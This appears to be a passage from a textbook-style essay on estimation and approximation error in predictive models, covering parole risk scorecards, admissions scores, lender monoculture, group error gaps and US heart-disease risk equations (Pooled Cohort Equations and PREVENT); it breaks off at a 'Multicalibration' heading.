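RisCanvi advises the people who make the decision, and they may ignore small differences in scores. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this at a selective university in the United States. They trained two models to predict admission from the same features, one on data from the 2020–21 admissions cycle and the other on data from that cycle and the one before. The models ranked applicants about equally well. For each of 19,545 applications in the next cycle, they randomly chose which model's score, from 1 to 10, the admissions officers would see.

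The models gave different scores to 73.2 per cent of applicants, and the average gap across all applicants was about 1.5 points on the ten-point scale. Which score was shown had little effect on admission. Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33, p = 0.21). The effect did not grow steadily with the size of the gap.

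The experiment rules out effects larger than about one percentage point. But only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in, so a one-point effect would still have raised a person's chances by about a quarter. The experiment also does not show whether officers gave the score little weight or only discounted small differences in it. They used it as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, and nobody was admitted or rejected automatically because of a score. The two models were trained on data from different years, so their disagreement partly reflects changes in the applicants, as well as chance.

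Courts and prisons may behave differently. Lee and colleagues cite research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, who found that judges in Virginia gave longer felony sentences when risk scores were higher and shorter ones when they were lower. Singh and Castillo refer to press reports of cases in Catalonia in which prison staff lowered a high RisCanvi result and gave their reasons, but prosecutors still cited the original score to oppose parole.

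### One model on different processors

A person's result can change even when nobody retrains the model. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) keeps the model, the records and the cut-off fixed and changes only the arithmetic that computes the score. One of the models tested, a small language model, made 204,204 decisions about income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission. Careful 32-bit arithmetic gave the same decisions as a more precise 64-bit reference. A faster setting that rounds numbers more coarsely changed 41 decisions on one type of processor and 39 on another, and the two sets of people only partly overlapped. Using 8-bit numbers, a common way to reduce the computing resources such models need, changed 3,654 decisions, including 822 of the 19,938 about readmission.

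The learned function stays the same and only its computation varies, so these changes are neither estimation error nor approximation error. With the faster setting, every changed decision was close to the cut-off. The effect barely showed up in group-level checks. Changing only the arithmetic altered decisions about individuals, but it altered none of the language model's audit results under the tests that Zhang and Chu had planned in advance.

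Simple scorecards largely avoid the problem. Zhang and Chu point out that a score made of small whole numbers is the same in all the usual number formats. The Catalan scorecards add up whole and half points, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic also represents exactly.

### Many deciders, one dataset

An applicant wrongly refused by one lender can try another. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study what happens when the second lender has learned from the same data. Suppose each of five lenders has a 0.2 chance of being wrong about an applicant. The chance that all five are wrong is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, if they trained on separate samples, but it is 0.2 if they all use the same model.

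Cohen and colleagues separate two reasons why models trained on the same data might all fail. Sometimes the failure depends on random choices made during training, and each lender can make a joint failure less likely by retraining with new random choices. Other failures come from the sample. If it contains no qualified applicants of a rare type, every model trained on it may reject such applicants, and retraining on the same data cannot supply the missing information. Cohen and colleagues prove that in such cases, reducing the chance of a joint failure to a small value γ can require a sample larger by a factor that grows with the logarithm of 1/γ.

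If a type of prisoner makes up one in a thousand of the population, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including none of them. A random sample the size of Singh and Castillo's RisCanvi training set, just over 10,000, has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of missing them all.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that when data are limited, it can be better to split them and train separate models than to use one model trained on all of them for everyone. Their result for two halves of a dataset assumes that the hypothesis class contains the truth, and if it does not, separate data may not help. For example, with 400 past borrowers of each kind, the additive scorecard has a 99.8 per cent chance of wrongly refusing the applicant whose only problem is a missed payment. Five lenders, each with its own sample of that size, would all refuse this applicant about 99 per cent of the time.

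### Does an arbitrary decision wrong the person?

Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that arbitrariness is a moral concern only in special circumstances. On their view, an isolated arbitrary decision need not wrong the person it misclassifies. Arbitrariness becomes a concern when many organisations use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, because a person may then arbitrarily lose a broad range of opportunities.

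It is unclear which side of this line RisCanvi falls on. It is one tool in one prison system, which makes a mistaken label look isolated. But a prisoner cannot apply to a different prison service, and the model is supposed to reassess them every six months. If it repeats the same mistake, that mistake can count against them in several decisions during their sentence, which looks much more like the exclusion that worries Creel and Hellman.

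Others think a single arbitrary decision can be enough to wrong someone. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024), which concerns the automatic removal of online posts, treats undue harm to one individual as a violation in its own right. When the result depends on which model a platform chose, the platform has in effect misapplied its rules on free expression to that person. A defender of Creel and Hellman could reply that the wrong is the misapplied rule, and that it would be just as wrong if every model agreed. This reply is weaker for forecasts of reoffending, because no rule determines the right forecast.

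Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, base the complaint on the decision-maker's own standards. A lender that refuses everyone above a certain true risk has committed itself to approving everyone below it. If equally well-supported models disagree about an applicant, the lender may have broken that commitment, and the three think this can justify overturning the decision. They also show how to calculate the minimum chance of a wrong decision. Suppose that 60 of 78 models refuse an applicant and 18 approve. Whichever decision is correct, at least 18 models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 23 per cent chance of being wrong.

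The person affected can use this argument without anyone knowing the true probability. But the 23 per cent describes the process of choosing a model, not the chance that this particular refusal is wrong. The argument can also miss approximation error almost completely. For the applicant refused by 99.8 per cent of additive scorecards, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.2 per cent, although nearly all of the refusals are mistaken.

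How much the disagreement matters also depends on why the models disagree. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish predictions that all lie close to the cut-off from predictions that are widely spread. If a prisoner's predictions range from just below the cut-off to just above it, either label may be nearly right, and the main objection is to attaching large consequences to a small difference. If they range from very low to very high, the data provide little information about that person's risk, and any confident label is hard to defend. In Catalonia, most of the disagreement was between predictions close to the cut-off.

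The law offers limited help so far. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024), which examines hiring under Canadian antidiscrimination law, found little earlier discussion of the legal consequences of arbitrary model choice. Antidiscrimination law mainly protects people treated worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex, and someone who got a worse result because of the choice of model may not be able to show that such a characteristic was the reason.

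### Averaging, drawing lots and taking the lowest score

The most common remedy is to train many models and let them vote. The result then depends much less on any one model, but a few votes still decide it when the models are evenly split. Cooper and colleagues therefore add the option of giving no prediction. In their main experiments, the vote counts only if a person's self-consistency is at least 0.75, which means that at least about 85 per cent of the models must agree. On the older census data, single models were wrong 17 per cent of the time. Under the new rule, the error rate was 8 per cent for the people who received a prediction, and it would have been close to 40 per cent for those who did not. The drawback is that someone else has to decide the remaining cases, which on COMPAS, with random forests, would be almost half of the total.

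Averaging reduces estimation error but not approximation error, because the average of many additive scorecards is another additive scorecard. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) names two main concerns for individuals, arbitrary results and results that are the same everywhere. Averaging to reduce the first can worsen the second. If every lender averages enough models trained on the same data, they will all refuse nearly the same people.

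Picking a model at random for each person has the opposite effect. If the models disagree about someone, that person would have a real chance of a favorable decision with each new decider. But the method is no more accurate on average than the models it draws from, and Singh and Castillo note that people affected by such decisions often dislike it. It would also be hard to explain to a prisoner that their scorecard was chosen at random.

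Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 scorecards produces, so that a person is labelled a likely recidivist only if all of them agree. They base this on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. They see doubt as part of the assessment because the Spanish prison law of 1979 already calls for a "probability judgment" before release. Prisoners usually cannot see the scoring rule or find out that an equally good one would have treated them better, but under this policy they do not need to. Each result also comes from a single scorecard that staff can read, unlike the result of a vote.

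On the 2019 releases, the policy had a balanced accuracy of 70.6 per cent, the highest of the policies compared. It wrongly labelled 27.8 per cent of non-recidivists, compared with 43.0 per cent for the point scorecards in the table, but missed 31.1 per cent of recidivists, compared with 17.0 per cent for the scorecards. Among the 1,881 people released, the policy wrongly labelled about 200 fewer people and missed nearly 80 more recidivists than the scorecards.

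Resolving disagreement may explain only part of this gain. The point scorecards wrongly labelled 26 per cent of non-recidivists in the training data and 43 per cent in 2019, so they were too severe on the new releases. One likely reason, which Singh and Castillo mention, is that the training data included people released between 2015 and 2018 only if they had returned. Taking the lowest score offsets this severity. A single scorecard with a higher cut-off might do much the same, but the comparison covered only voting, random choice, and the lowest and highest scores.

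The policy also depends on which models are in the pool. Adding a scorecard can lower a prisoner's score but never raise it, so with enough scorecards almost anyone near the cut-off would count as low risk. The prison service would have to fix the pool before assessing anyone and decide what happens when it retrains the models. Otherwise, a prisoner who has finished a course or stopped using drugs could find that the new scorecards give less weight to those changes.

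Singh and Castillo defend using the lowest score for punitive decisions, where an overestimate harms the person. The same rule would do harm where a high score brings help, such as a place in a hospital's follow-up programme, because it would deny help to the people whose scores were least certain.

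## Income and intensive-care predictions: how gaps between groups change as data grow

Singh and Castillo kept their training records fixed and compared many models. Training the same method on larger and larger samples can also separate the two errors, since only estimation error should shrink. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, used this idea to study why a model makes more mistakes about one group than another. They argued that collecting more data is often a better way to close such gaps than constraining the model, which researchers had mostly tried and which can make it less accurate.

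### Splitting a gap into three parts

They choose a measure of error, such as the Brier score or the share of wrong yes-or-no predictions, average it within each group, and split the average into noise N, bias B and variance V. For groups 0 and 1,

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

Bias here includes approximation error and estimation bias. More records from the group with higher variance reduce a gap in variance. Reducing a gap in bias requires a different model class, and reducing a gap in noise requires new features.

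If the groups differ in noise, a model using the same features can close the gap only if its predictions for at least one group are worse than they could be. Some correction methods do this deliberately by randomising some predictions. Chen and colleagues think this is unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

When error is measured as the share of wrong predictions, variance can also lower a group's error. If the typical model misclassifies a person, a model trained on a different sample may occasionally classify that person correctly by chance.

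### A learning curve for each group

To estimate what more data would do, Chen and colleagues train the same method on samples of different sizes and fit a curve to each group's error:

error with n records = a·n^(−b) + d

The numbers a and b determine how large the removable part of the error is and how fast it shrinks, and d is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

The gap between two groups' errors need not shrink as data grow, even if both errors always fall. Suppose one group's error is 0.20 + n^(−0.5) and the other's is 0.10 + 4n^(−0.5), where n is the number of records from each group. With 100 records from each, the errors are 0.30 and 0.50. With 900, both are about 0.23. With 10,000, they are 0.21 and 0.14, and with unlimited data they would be 0.20 and 0.10. The gap closes and then reopens, with the first group now having the higher error. Chen and colleagues show that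 two curves of this form can cross at most twice.

### Income

The first dataset has census records of 32,561 people, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The random forests trained on it do not use sex as an input. A false negative is a person who earns more than $50,000 but is predicted to earn less, and a false positive is the reverse.

| | Men | Women | Gap | Projected gap with unlimited data |
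|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 0.388 | 0.448 | 0.060 | about 0.04 |
| False positive rate | 0.111 | 0.033 | 0.078 | about 0.08 |

The gap in false negatives fell by 40 per cent as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records, so much of the gap in the small sample came from estimation error. The projection suggests that about a third of the remaining gap would also disappear with more data. The gap in false positives is already at its projected limit.

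Chen and colleagues then looked for the groups with the largest gap. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41 per cent of high-earning women and 16 per cent of high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54 per cent of high-earning women and 46 per cent of high-earning men. They suggest that the features may explain male managers' salaries better than female managers' salaries, in which case a finer breakdown of managerial jobs could help.

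### Intensive care and book reviews

The second task was to predict which of 25,879 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital would die there, using the notes staff wrote in the first 48 hours. The model was a logistic regression on the 10,000 most frequent words. Its error was highest for patients whose recorded ethnicity was "Other" and lowest for Hispanic patients. White patients, 71 per cent of the total, did not have the lowest error, so group size alone does not explain the ranking. Death rates explain some of it, since a model that predicted survival for everyone would misclassify 18 per cent of the "Other" group and 10 per cent of the Hispanic group. But the model's error rates for Black and Hispanic patients were very different, even though the two groups died at similar rates.

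As the training set grew, every group's error fell and appeared to level off, and some differences between groups shrank. For patients whose notes mentioned cancer, error rates ranged from 12 to 30 per cent across the groups, and more records did not reduce every group's error. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend collecting more features for these patients, such as laboratory results.

The third dataset has 13,244 book reviews, 18 per cent of which are of books by women, and the model predicts the star rating from the text. The mean squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. The fitted limits of these errors as the data grow were 0.0011 and 0.0013, which suggests that more data could close the gap. When Chen and colleagues fixed the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and added reviews of women's books, the error for women's books fell well below that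 for men's.

The fitted limits are hard to believe. The ratings have a variance of about 1, so a limit of 0.001 would mean that a review's words determine its rating almost perfectly. But two readers can write nearly the same review, and one can give four stars and the other five. The experiment with added reviews is better evidence that the gap came from having too few reviews of women's books.

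### What the limit cannot show

The limit d is the sum of the noise and the approximation error. The curve does not separate them, although they need different remedies. The advice about cancer patients assumes that their high limit comes from noise. But the model adds up one weight per word, so it may miss the effects of combinations of words. In that case, a richer model trained on the same notes might do as well as one given laboratory results.

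Fitting curves for several model classes can partly separate noise from approximation error. Under squared error, noise is the same for every model that uses the same features, so any difference between the errors that two models approach as data grow is a difference in approximation error. On the income data, logistic regression and decision trees gave similar results to random forests. This suggests noise, though all three could share the same approximation error.

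Chen and colleagues also tried to estimate the noise directly, as the share of people whom even the best model would misclassify. One method gave a range of 0.10 to 0.19 for men and 0.04 to 0.07 for women. Another gave upper limits of 0.040 for men and 0.027 for women. The two ranges for men do not overlap, so at least one method is wrong. Both gave higher figures for men, but neither shows how much of the gap the noise explains.

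The limit is also hard to estimate, because at practical sample sizes most of the curve's value comes from the part that shrinks as data grow. Chen and colleagues ran a test on artificial data with known noise, and extrapolating from small samples did not recover the noise accurately. *Logistic regression models for patient-level prediction based on massive observational data* (2020) reports that such curves fit very well within the range of the data, but leaves open whether they can predict performance beyond it. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) review many curves with this shape and others on which performance gets worse with more data, and conclude that no universal model exists. The projected gaps of 0.04 and 0.08 are therefore rough estimates.

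### What a gap says about two people

A group gap is a difference between averages, so it can be zero while similar people get different decisions. Suppose one group consists of the invented lender's applicants with neither feature, and the other of applicants with only a missed payment. The true risks are equal, and the best additive scorecard is wrong by 0.10 about everyone in both groups. Both groups therefore have a Brier score of 0.17, with no gap between them, yet only the first group gets loans. Comparing false positive rates would have revealed the problem.

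Groups can also have different Brier scores when the model predicts everyone's true risk exactly. If every member of one group has a true risk of 0.10 and every member of another has 0.40, the scores are 0.09 and 0.24. The gap of 0.15 comes entirely from noise in the outcomes.

A gap between groups is still useful evidence, because an auditor can measure it without knowing anyone's true probability. It gives the auditor a reason to look for the people the model misjudges, as Chen and colleagues did when they separated managers from other workers.

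### One model for two groups

Some decision-makers have to use the same model for everyone. American law prohibits lending decisions based on race or sex, and lawyers commonly read it as ruling out separate models for different groups. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study how estimation error affects each group in this situation. Their frontier is the set of models for which reducing either group's error, or the gap between the two errors, would increase at least one of the other two quantities. With a finite sample, a designer who aims for one model on this frontier gets a different model.

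Suppose a linear model has one feature, and the best coefficient is 1 for the red group and 3 for the blue group. If the feature has an average square of 1 in both groups, a shared coefficient β adds (β − 1)² to the red group's average squared error and (β − 3)² to the blue group's. A designer who weighs the groups equally aims for β = 2, which adds 1 to each group's error. This increase is approximation error caused by using one model for both groups.

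Now suppose the sample gives a coefficient of 2.1. The red group's error rises by 0.21 to 1.21, and the blue group's falls by 0.19 to 0.81, so the average rises by only 0.01. If the best coefficient were 2 for both groups, the same estimate would add only 0.01 to each group's error. Estimation error can therefore shift much more error from one group to the other than it adds to the average, but only when the shared model already fits the groups imperfectly.

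The average loss from estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records, but the transfers between groups shrink only in proportion to 1/√n. With a hundred times as many records, the average loss falls to a hundredth of its size and the transfers fall to a tenth. In large samples, a given group gains from estimation error about half the time, but whenever one group gains, the other group's loss counts for more in the designer's weighted total.

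Some of the effect remains after averaging over samples. The same mistake in a coefficient causes a larger loss for a group whose features vary more widely. In one simulation, Fallah and colleagues gave each group 30 records and 15 features, but made one group's features vary 2.5 times as widely. If the designer knows how the features are distributed, that group's expected loss is 2.5², or 6.25, times as high. In another simulation, the groups had 50 and 30 records but identically distributed features, and their losses were about equal.

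Equal numbers of records from each group do not guarantee equal prediction error. When the designer knows the feature distributions, the best sampling plan takes more records from a group that has more weight in the objective, noisier outcomes or more widely varying features. When the designer must estimate those distributions and the groups need very different coefficients, the best plan is closer to equal numbers.

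*Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem* (Cousins, 2022) explains that a learner that searches many candidate models is more likely to overfit groups with few records, so a model can look fair on the training data but be biased against those groups in use. Suppose a lender chooses among 1,000 scorecards. By a standard bound that Cousins uses, the chosen scorecard's training error rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, within 0.023 of the true rate for a group with 10,000 records, but only within 0.23 for a group with 100. These are worst-case margins, but they show why a small gap between groups on the training data is weak evidence of fairness. Cousins proposes choosing the model by its error plus such a margin, so that uncertainty about a small group counts against a model.

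This is consistent with the simulation with unequal samples, because Fallah and colleagues compare the harms of one shared mistake, while Cousins compares a model's error on the training records with its error on new people.

Fitting a separate model for each group would remove the approximation error that comes from sharing one model, but would increase estimation error. When Chen and colleagues fitted separate models for men and women, both groups' error rates rose. *To Pool or Not To Pool* (2024) reports a simulation with three groups that made up 75, 20 and 5 per cent of the data. The shared model was almost always better for the two smaller groups until the smallest had about 1,600 records.

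### When more data widens a gap

The gap between groups can grow even when all the new records come from the same population. As the invented lender collects more records, its additive scorecard wrongly refuses fewer applicants with neither feature and more applicants with only a missed payment.

*The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) cites a study of census data by Frances Ding and colleagues, which found that gaps between groups may widen with more data even as overall accuracy improves. In their own experiments, Shen, Raji and Chen predicted deaths in intensive care at 12 American hospitals. Adding records from the three most similar hospitals narrowed the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups at one hospital from 0.329 to 0.050, but widened it at another from 0.198 to 0.448. They suspect small samples are the cause. The second hospital had only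 42 Black patients among 2,529, so a test set of 400 would include about seven, and one patient could move that group's accuracy by 14 percentage points.

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, came closer to repeating the learning-curve test. They doubled each hospital's training set from 1,000 to 2,000 records, adding patients from either the same hospital or another one. Adding records from the same hospital generally raised accuracy, but at one hospital accuracy sometimes fell for Black patients and for the "Other" group. Two sample sizes are too few to trace a learning curve, and some of these changes may be due to chance.

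Records from another hospital can also bring in a different relation between features and outcomes, so the learned function may move towards the wrong target. In *When More is Less* (2023), adding a second hospital's dataset lowered accuracy for the worst-served group in 43 per cent of cases, even though the researchers tested the model on data from that second hospital. They attribute the drop to misleading correlations that appear when the datasets are combined.

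Choosing sources with more patients from the disadvantaged group did not reliably help either. Tan and colleagues found no significant relation between a group's share of the added data and the change in the model's accuracy for that group. A better guide was whether the model predicted about the right number of deaths in the group. If 15 per cent of a group die and the model predicts death for 5 per cent, it must be wrong about at least 10 per cent of the group. Sources that brought the predicted death rate closer to the actual one tended to raise accuracy for the group.

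*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) also finds that a group's share of the training data is crucial to the model's results for that group in some cases and irrelevant in others. It proposes using the trained model's internal representations of the groups to predict which case applies. It also warns that people could misuse this finding to avoid paying for data on marginalised groups.

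## Heart-disease risk equations: small samples, a fixed formula and their repair

From 2013, American doctors had separate heart-disease equations for Black and white patients, whereas American lenders, by the common reading of the law, must use one model for everyone. About ten years later, doctors began moving to a formula without race, so the two approaches can be compared on the same disease.

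### Four equations

*2013 ACC/AHA Guideline on the Assessment of Cardiovascular Risk* (Goff, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues, 2013) presented the Pooled Cohort Equations, published for the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association. The equations estimate the chance that a person aged 40 to 79 with no history of cardiovascular disease will have a heart attack or stroke, or die of coronary heart disease, within ten years. The features are age, total cholesterol, HDL ("good") cholesterol, systolic blood pressure, use of blood-pressure medication, diabetes and smoking. A companion guideline set a cut-off of 7.5 per cent for recommending cholesterol-lowering statins.

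The doctor uses one of four equations, depending on the patient's sex and race. The data came from five studies that recruited people and recorded what happened to them over many years.

| Equation | Participants | First events |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 11,240 | 902 |
| White men | 9,098 | 1,259 |
| Black women | 2,641 | 290 |
| Black men | 1,647 | 238 |

Only 4,288 of the 24,626 participants (17 per cent) were Black. The number of events matters even more than the number of people, and the equation for Black men was fitted to 238 events. Goff and colleagues had too little data on other groups to fit equations for them. They suggested that doctors use the equations for white people for those patients, and warned that these would probably overestimate risk for Hispanic and Asian Americans.

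### One man's risk under two equations

Yadlowsky, Hayward and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Implications of Revised Pooled Cohort Equations for Estimating Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, describe a 46-year-old man who smokes and does not have diabetes. He has a total cholesterol of 262 mg/dL, an HDL cholesterol of 33 mg/dL and an untreated blood pressure of 108. His estimated risk is 10.9 per cent if he is white and 6.7 per cent if he is Black, so he is above the cut-off for a statin only if he is white.

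The published weights show where the gap comes from. Each equation multiplies the logarithms of the man's measurements by its weights and adds up the results to get a total, T. Then

risk = 1 − S^exp(T − M)

where M is the average total in that equation's group, and S is the chance that someone with an average total has no event in ten years.

| | White men's equation | Black men's equation |
|---|---|---|
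| Age | 47.26 | 9.45 |
| Total cholesterol | 9.21 | 1.68 |
| HDL cholesterol | −4.26 | −1.07 |
| Blood pressure | 8.26 | 8.47 |
| Smoking | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Total, T (before rounding the terms) | 61.44 | 19.08 |
| Group average, M | 61.18 | 19.54 |
| S | 0.9144 | 0.8954 |

In the white men's equation, T − M is 0.26 and exp(0.26) is about 1.29, so the risk is 1 − 0.9144^1.29, or 10.9 per cent. In the Black men's equation, T − M is −0.46, and the risk is 1 − 0.8954^0.63, or 6.7 per cent.

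If the man did not smoke, the two estimates would be 4.3 and 3.9 per cent, so most of the gap comes from smoking. In the white men's equation, smoking multiplies the rate of events by 2.6 at age 46 but by only 1.2 at age 70. The Black men's equation has no interaction between smoking and age, so smoking multiplies the rate by 1.7 at every age. Goff and colleagues kept an interaction with age only if it passed tests based mainly on statistical significance. With 238 events instead of 1,259, an interaction's standard error is about 2.3 times as large, so a real one could easily fail the test. If so, the missing term is estimation error, since the same method would have kept it with enough records.

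Significance tests can also keep terms that chance has exaggerated. In the Black women's equation, a rise in untreated blood pressure from 120 to 160 multiplies the rate of events by 4.7 at age 40 and by 1.8 at age 70. In the white women's equation, it multiplies the rate by 1.8 at every age.

The equations give plausible results for a typical patient. In Goff and colleagues' example, a 55-year-old non-smoker with average cholesterol and blood pressure has a risk of 5.3 per cent if he is a white man and 6.1 per cent if he is a Black man. This fits earlier research finding that Black adults generally have somewhat higher risk. The strange estimates appear further from the average, where there are few similar people to fit an equation to.

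### New data, a new method, or both

Yadlowsky and colleagues refitted the equations twice to separate the effect of old data from that of the fitting method. They held back a fifth of the records for testing.

The first refit kept the 2013 method but changed the data. It dropped the original Framingham study, whose participants were 30 to 62 years old in 1948, and added two more recent studies. This raised the number of Black participants from 4,288 to 7,835.

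For the second refit, they used the same new data but changed the method. They fitted one equation for each sex, with race as a feature, so that Black and white patients' records helped to estimate the same weights, and they replaced the significance tests with a penalty that shrinks weights the data support only weakly. Both changes reduce estimation error. The second refit also dropped the assumption that a risk factor multiplies the rate of events by the same amount throughout the ten years. The 2013 data violated this assumption, so making it caused approximation error.

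The table shows the calibration slope, which compares observed with predicted rates, on the held-back records. The ideal slope is 1, and a slope below 1 means the equation overestimates risk.

| Group | 2013 equations | New data, old method | New data, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.73 | 1.24 | 0.92 |
| Black men | 0.72 | 1.05 | 0.87 |
| White women | 1.07 | 1.34 | 1.08 |
| White men | 0.94 | 1.31 | 1.10 |

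The first refit, which changed only the data, improved the results for Black men but worsened them for white patients. It predicted twice the observed rate for people at low risk and 87 per cent of the observed rate for those at high risk. Only the second refit, which also used the new method, passed the calibration test in all four groups. The new method was not enough without the new data. It was markedly less accurate when Yadlowsky and colleagues fitted it to people who had enrolled before 2000 and tested it on later participants.

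The 2013 equations overestimated risk by 20 per cent on average, and old data are a likely cause. Heart attacks and strokes were less common in the population that doctors were treating than in the one the data came from. This mismatch is distinct from both estimation error and approximation error.

Yadlowsky and colleagues calculated the risk of people in a national health survey twice, once as if they were Black and once as if they were white. From earlier research, they judged a ratio of Black to white risk between 0.7 and 2.5 to be plausible. The 2013 equations put about 3.9 million Black adults, a third of those eligible, outside that range. For 1 in 29 Black adults, the estimate was implausible and also fell on the opposite side of the 7.5 per cent cut-off from that of an otherwise identical white person. New data reduced this to 1 in 71, and the new method to fewer than 1 in 100. The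 first improvement was not due only to more recent data, because the new data also included nearly twice as many Black participants.

Here are four of the ten pairs of patients that Yadlowsky and colleagues print, with risks in per cent.

| Patient | 2013: white | 2013: Black | Revised: white | Revised: Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 46, smoker, high cholesterol | 10.9 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Man, 68, non-smoker | 14.6 | 9.7 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
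| Man, 41, diabetes, treated blood pressure of 133 | 1.9 | 9.9 | 3.8 | 9.3 |
| Woman, 41, smoker, treated blood pressure of 186 | 6.3 | 26.7 | 5.7 | 11.8 |

The revision brings most of the estimates closer together, but the two people in a pair do not always get the same treatment. The two 46-year-olds now fall on the same side of the cut-off, although their ratio, 0.67, is still just outside the plausible range. The two 68-year-olds were both above the cut-off in 2013, and now only the white man is. Of the ten pairs, four are now on opposite sides of the cut-off, down from six.

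The revised equations moved about 11.8 million American adults from above the 7.5 per cent risk cut-off to below it, and nobody in the survey moved the other way. About 1 in 14 of the people moved down (7 per cent) later had an event, which is only just below the cut-off. With a cut-off of 10 per cent, the figure was about 1 in 9 (11 per cent), so if these counts cover the full ten years, that group as a whole belonged above the cut-off. Yadlowsky and colleagues say that doctors, patients and guideline committees need to discuss the harm of treating fewer people.

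### Millions of records and no race

The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, released in 2023, have largely replaced the older ones. According to *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment and Lipid-Lowering Therapy Recommendations in Primary Prevention*, the developers fitted PREVENT to 3,281,919 people in 25 American datasets and tested it on 3,330,085 more. PREVENT has separate equations for women and men but does not use race. *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* (2026) gives the goal of removing race from clinical algorithms as one reason. The new inputs include kidney function and statin use, and doctors can add a measure of blood sugar, a urine test and a deprivation index for the patient's neighbourhood.

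The larger sample greatly reduces estimation error. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* (2026) puts the share of Black participants at 13 per cent. That is about 430,000 people, a hundred times as many as in 2013. With a hundred times as many similar records, a standard error falls to a tenth of its previous size. The real gain is probably smaller, because PREVENT's developers followed people for only 4.8 years on average.

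Suppose 9 per cent of Black patients and 6 per cent of other patients with a certain set of features have an event. If 13 per cent of the people with these features are Black, a formula without race tends towards 0.13 × 9 + 0.87 × 6, or 6.4 per cent. It underestimates the Black patients' risk by 2.6 percentage points, and more records would only bring its estimate closer to 6.4 per cent. This is an approximation error if race counts as a feature. Otherwise, the true probability p is 6.4 per cent for everyone with these features, and the difference between the groups is part of the noise. Either way, the remedy is to add a feature that accounts for the difference, which need not be race.

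Guidelines have adopted PREVENT quickly. *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline*, a commentary on the new American cholesterol guideline, reports that PREVENT replaces the Pooled Cohort Equations for adults aged 30 to 79 without known cardiovascular disease. A ten-year risk below 3 per cent is low, 3 to 5 per cent is borderline, 5 to 10 per cent is intermediate and 10 per cent or more is high. Doctors should combine the estimate with other facts, such as a family history of early heart disease. The 2025 American guideline on high blood pressure also uses PREVENT. *The coverage gap in PREVENT* (2026) reports that three guidelines in all use it, but that the laboratory values it requires are often missing for patients in community health centres and emergency departments.

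Validation studies agree that PREVENT is better on average than the older equations, but not that it is equally good for everyone. Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues compared its predictions with deaths among participants in a nationally representative survey and found it clearly better (*External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations*, 2024). Yan, Bacong and colleagues found the same in 361,778 primary care patients, a third of them Asian or Hispanic (*Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, 2025).

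Harris, Bilker and Hennessy (2026), in *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations*, summarise two larger studies with less even results. Among 2.5 million veterans, the calibration slope was 1.09 overall but 1.29 for Black veterans, so PREVENT underestimated their risk. Recalibration closed only part of the gap. Among 406,230 patients at Duke University's health system, PREVENT underestimated risk for Black patients, people in the most deprived neighbourhoods and people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Adding race and social conditions to the model made little difference, so leaving out race is probably not the main cause of the underestimation there.

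Harris and colleagues suggest another cause. The chance of a heart attack within ten years depends partly on the chance of dying of something else first. PREVENT treats all such deaths as one category, so its predictions depend on the mix of causes in its original data, where cancer was prominent. Harris and colleagues expect it to underestimate heart risk in populations with relatively more deaths from overdose, suicide and injury. This would be an approximation error, but nobody has tested the idea directly. More deaths from other causes would alone leave fewer people alive to have heart attacks, so the explanation requires that the extra deaths fall mainly on people at low risk of heart disease.

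Some of the gap at Duke may also come from how the researchers counted events. They treated patients who died of other causes as if they had left the study and could still have had a heart attack, which inflates the observed rate most in groups with many such deaths. The study of veterans avoided this problem and still found a gap.

Errors also differ by race and ethnicity. In *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* (2026), the ratio of predicted to observed risk was 0.84 for white patients, 1.18 for Asian patients as a whole and 1.39 for Korean patients. If these averages held for two patients, each with a true risk of 5.5 per cent, the estimate would be 4.6 per cent (borderline) for the white patient and 7.6 per cent (intermediate) for the Korean patient.

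A formula can also be inaccurate for a group defined by a feature it leaves out. *Performance of the Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events Calculator* (2026) followed 30,687 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, which PREVENT does not include as a feature. They had 2.25 times as many heart attacks and strokes as PREVENT predicted, but only 1.38 times as many as the older equations predicted. The older equations generally overestimated risk, which may have partly offset the error from leaving out arthritis. If so, correcting the general overestimate would have made the estimates worse for these patients.

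### Multicalibration

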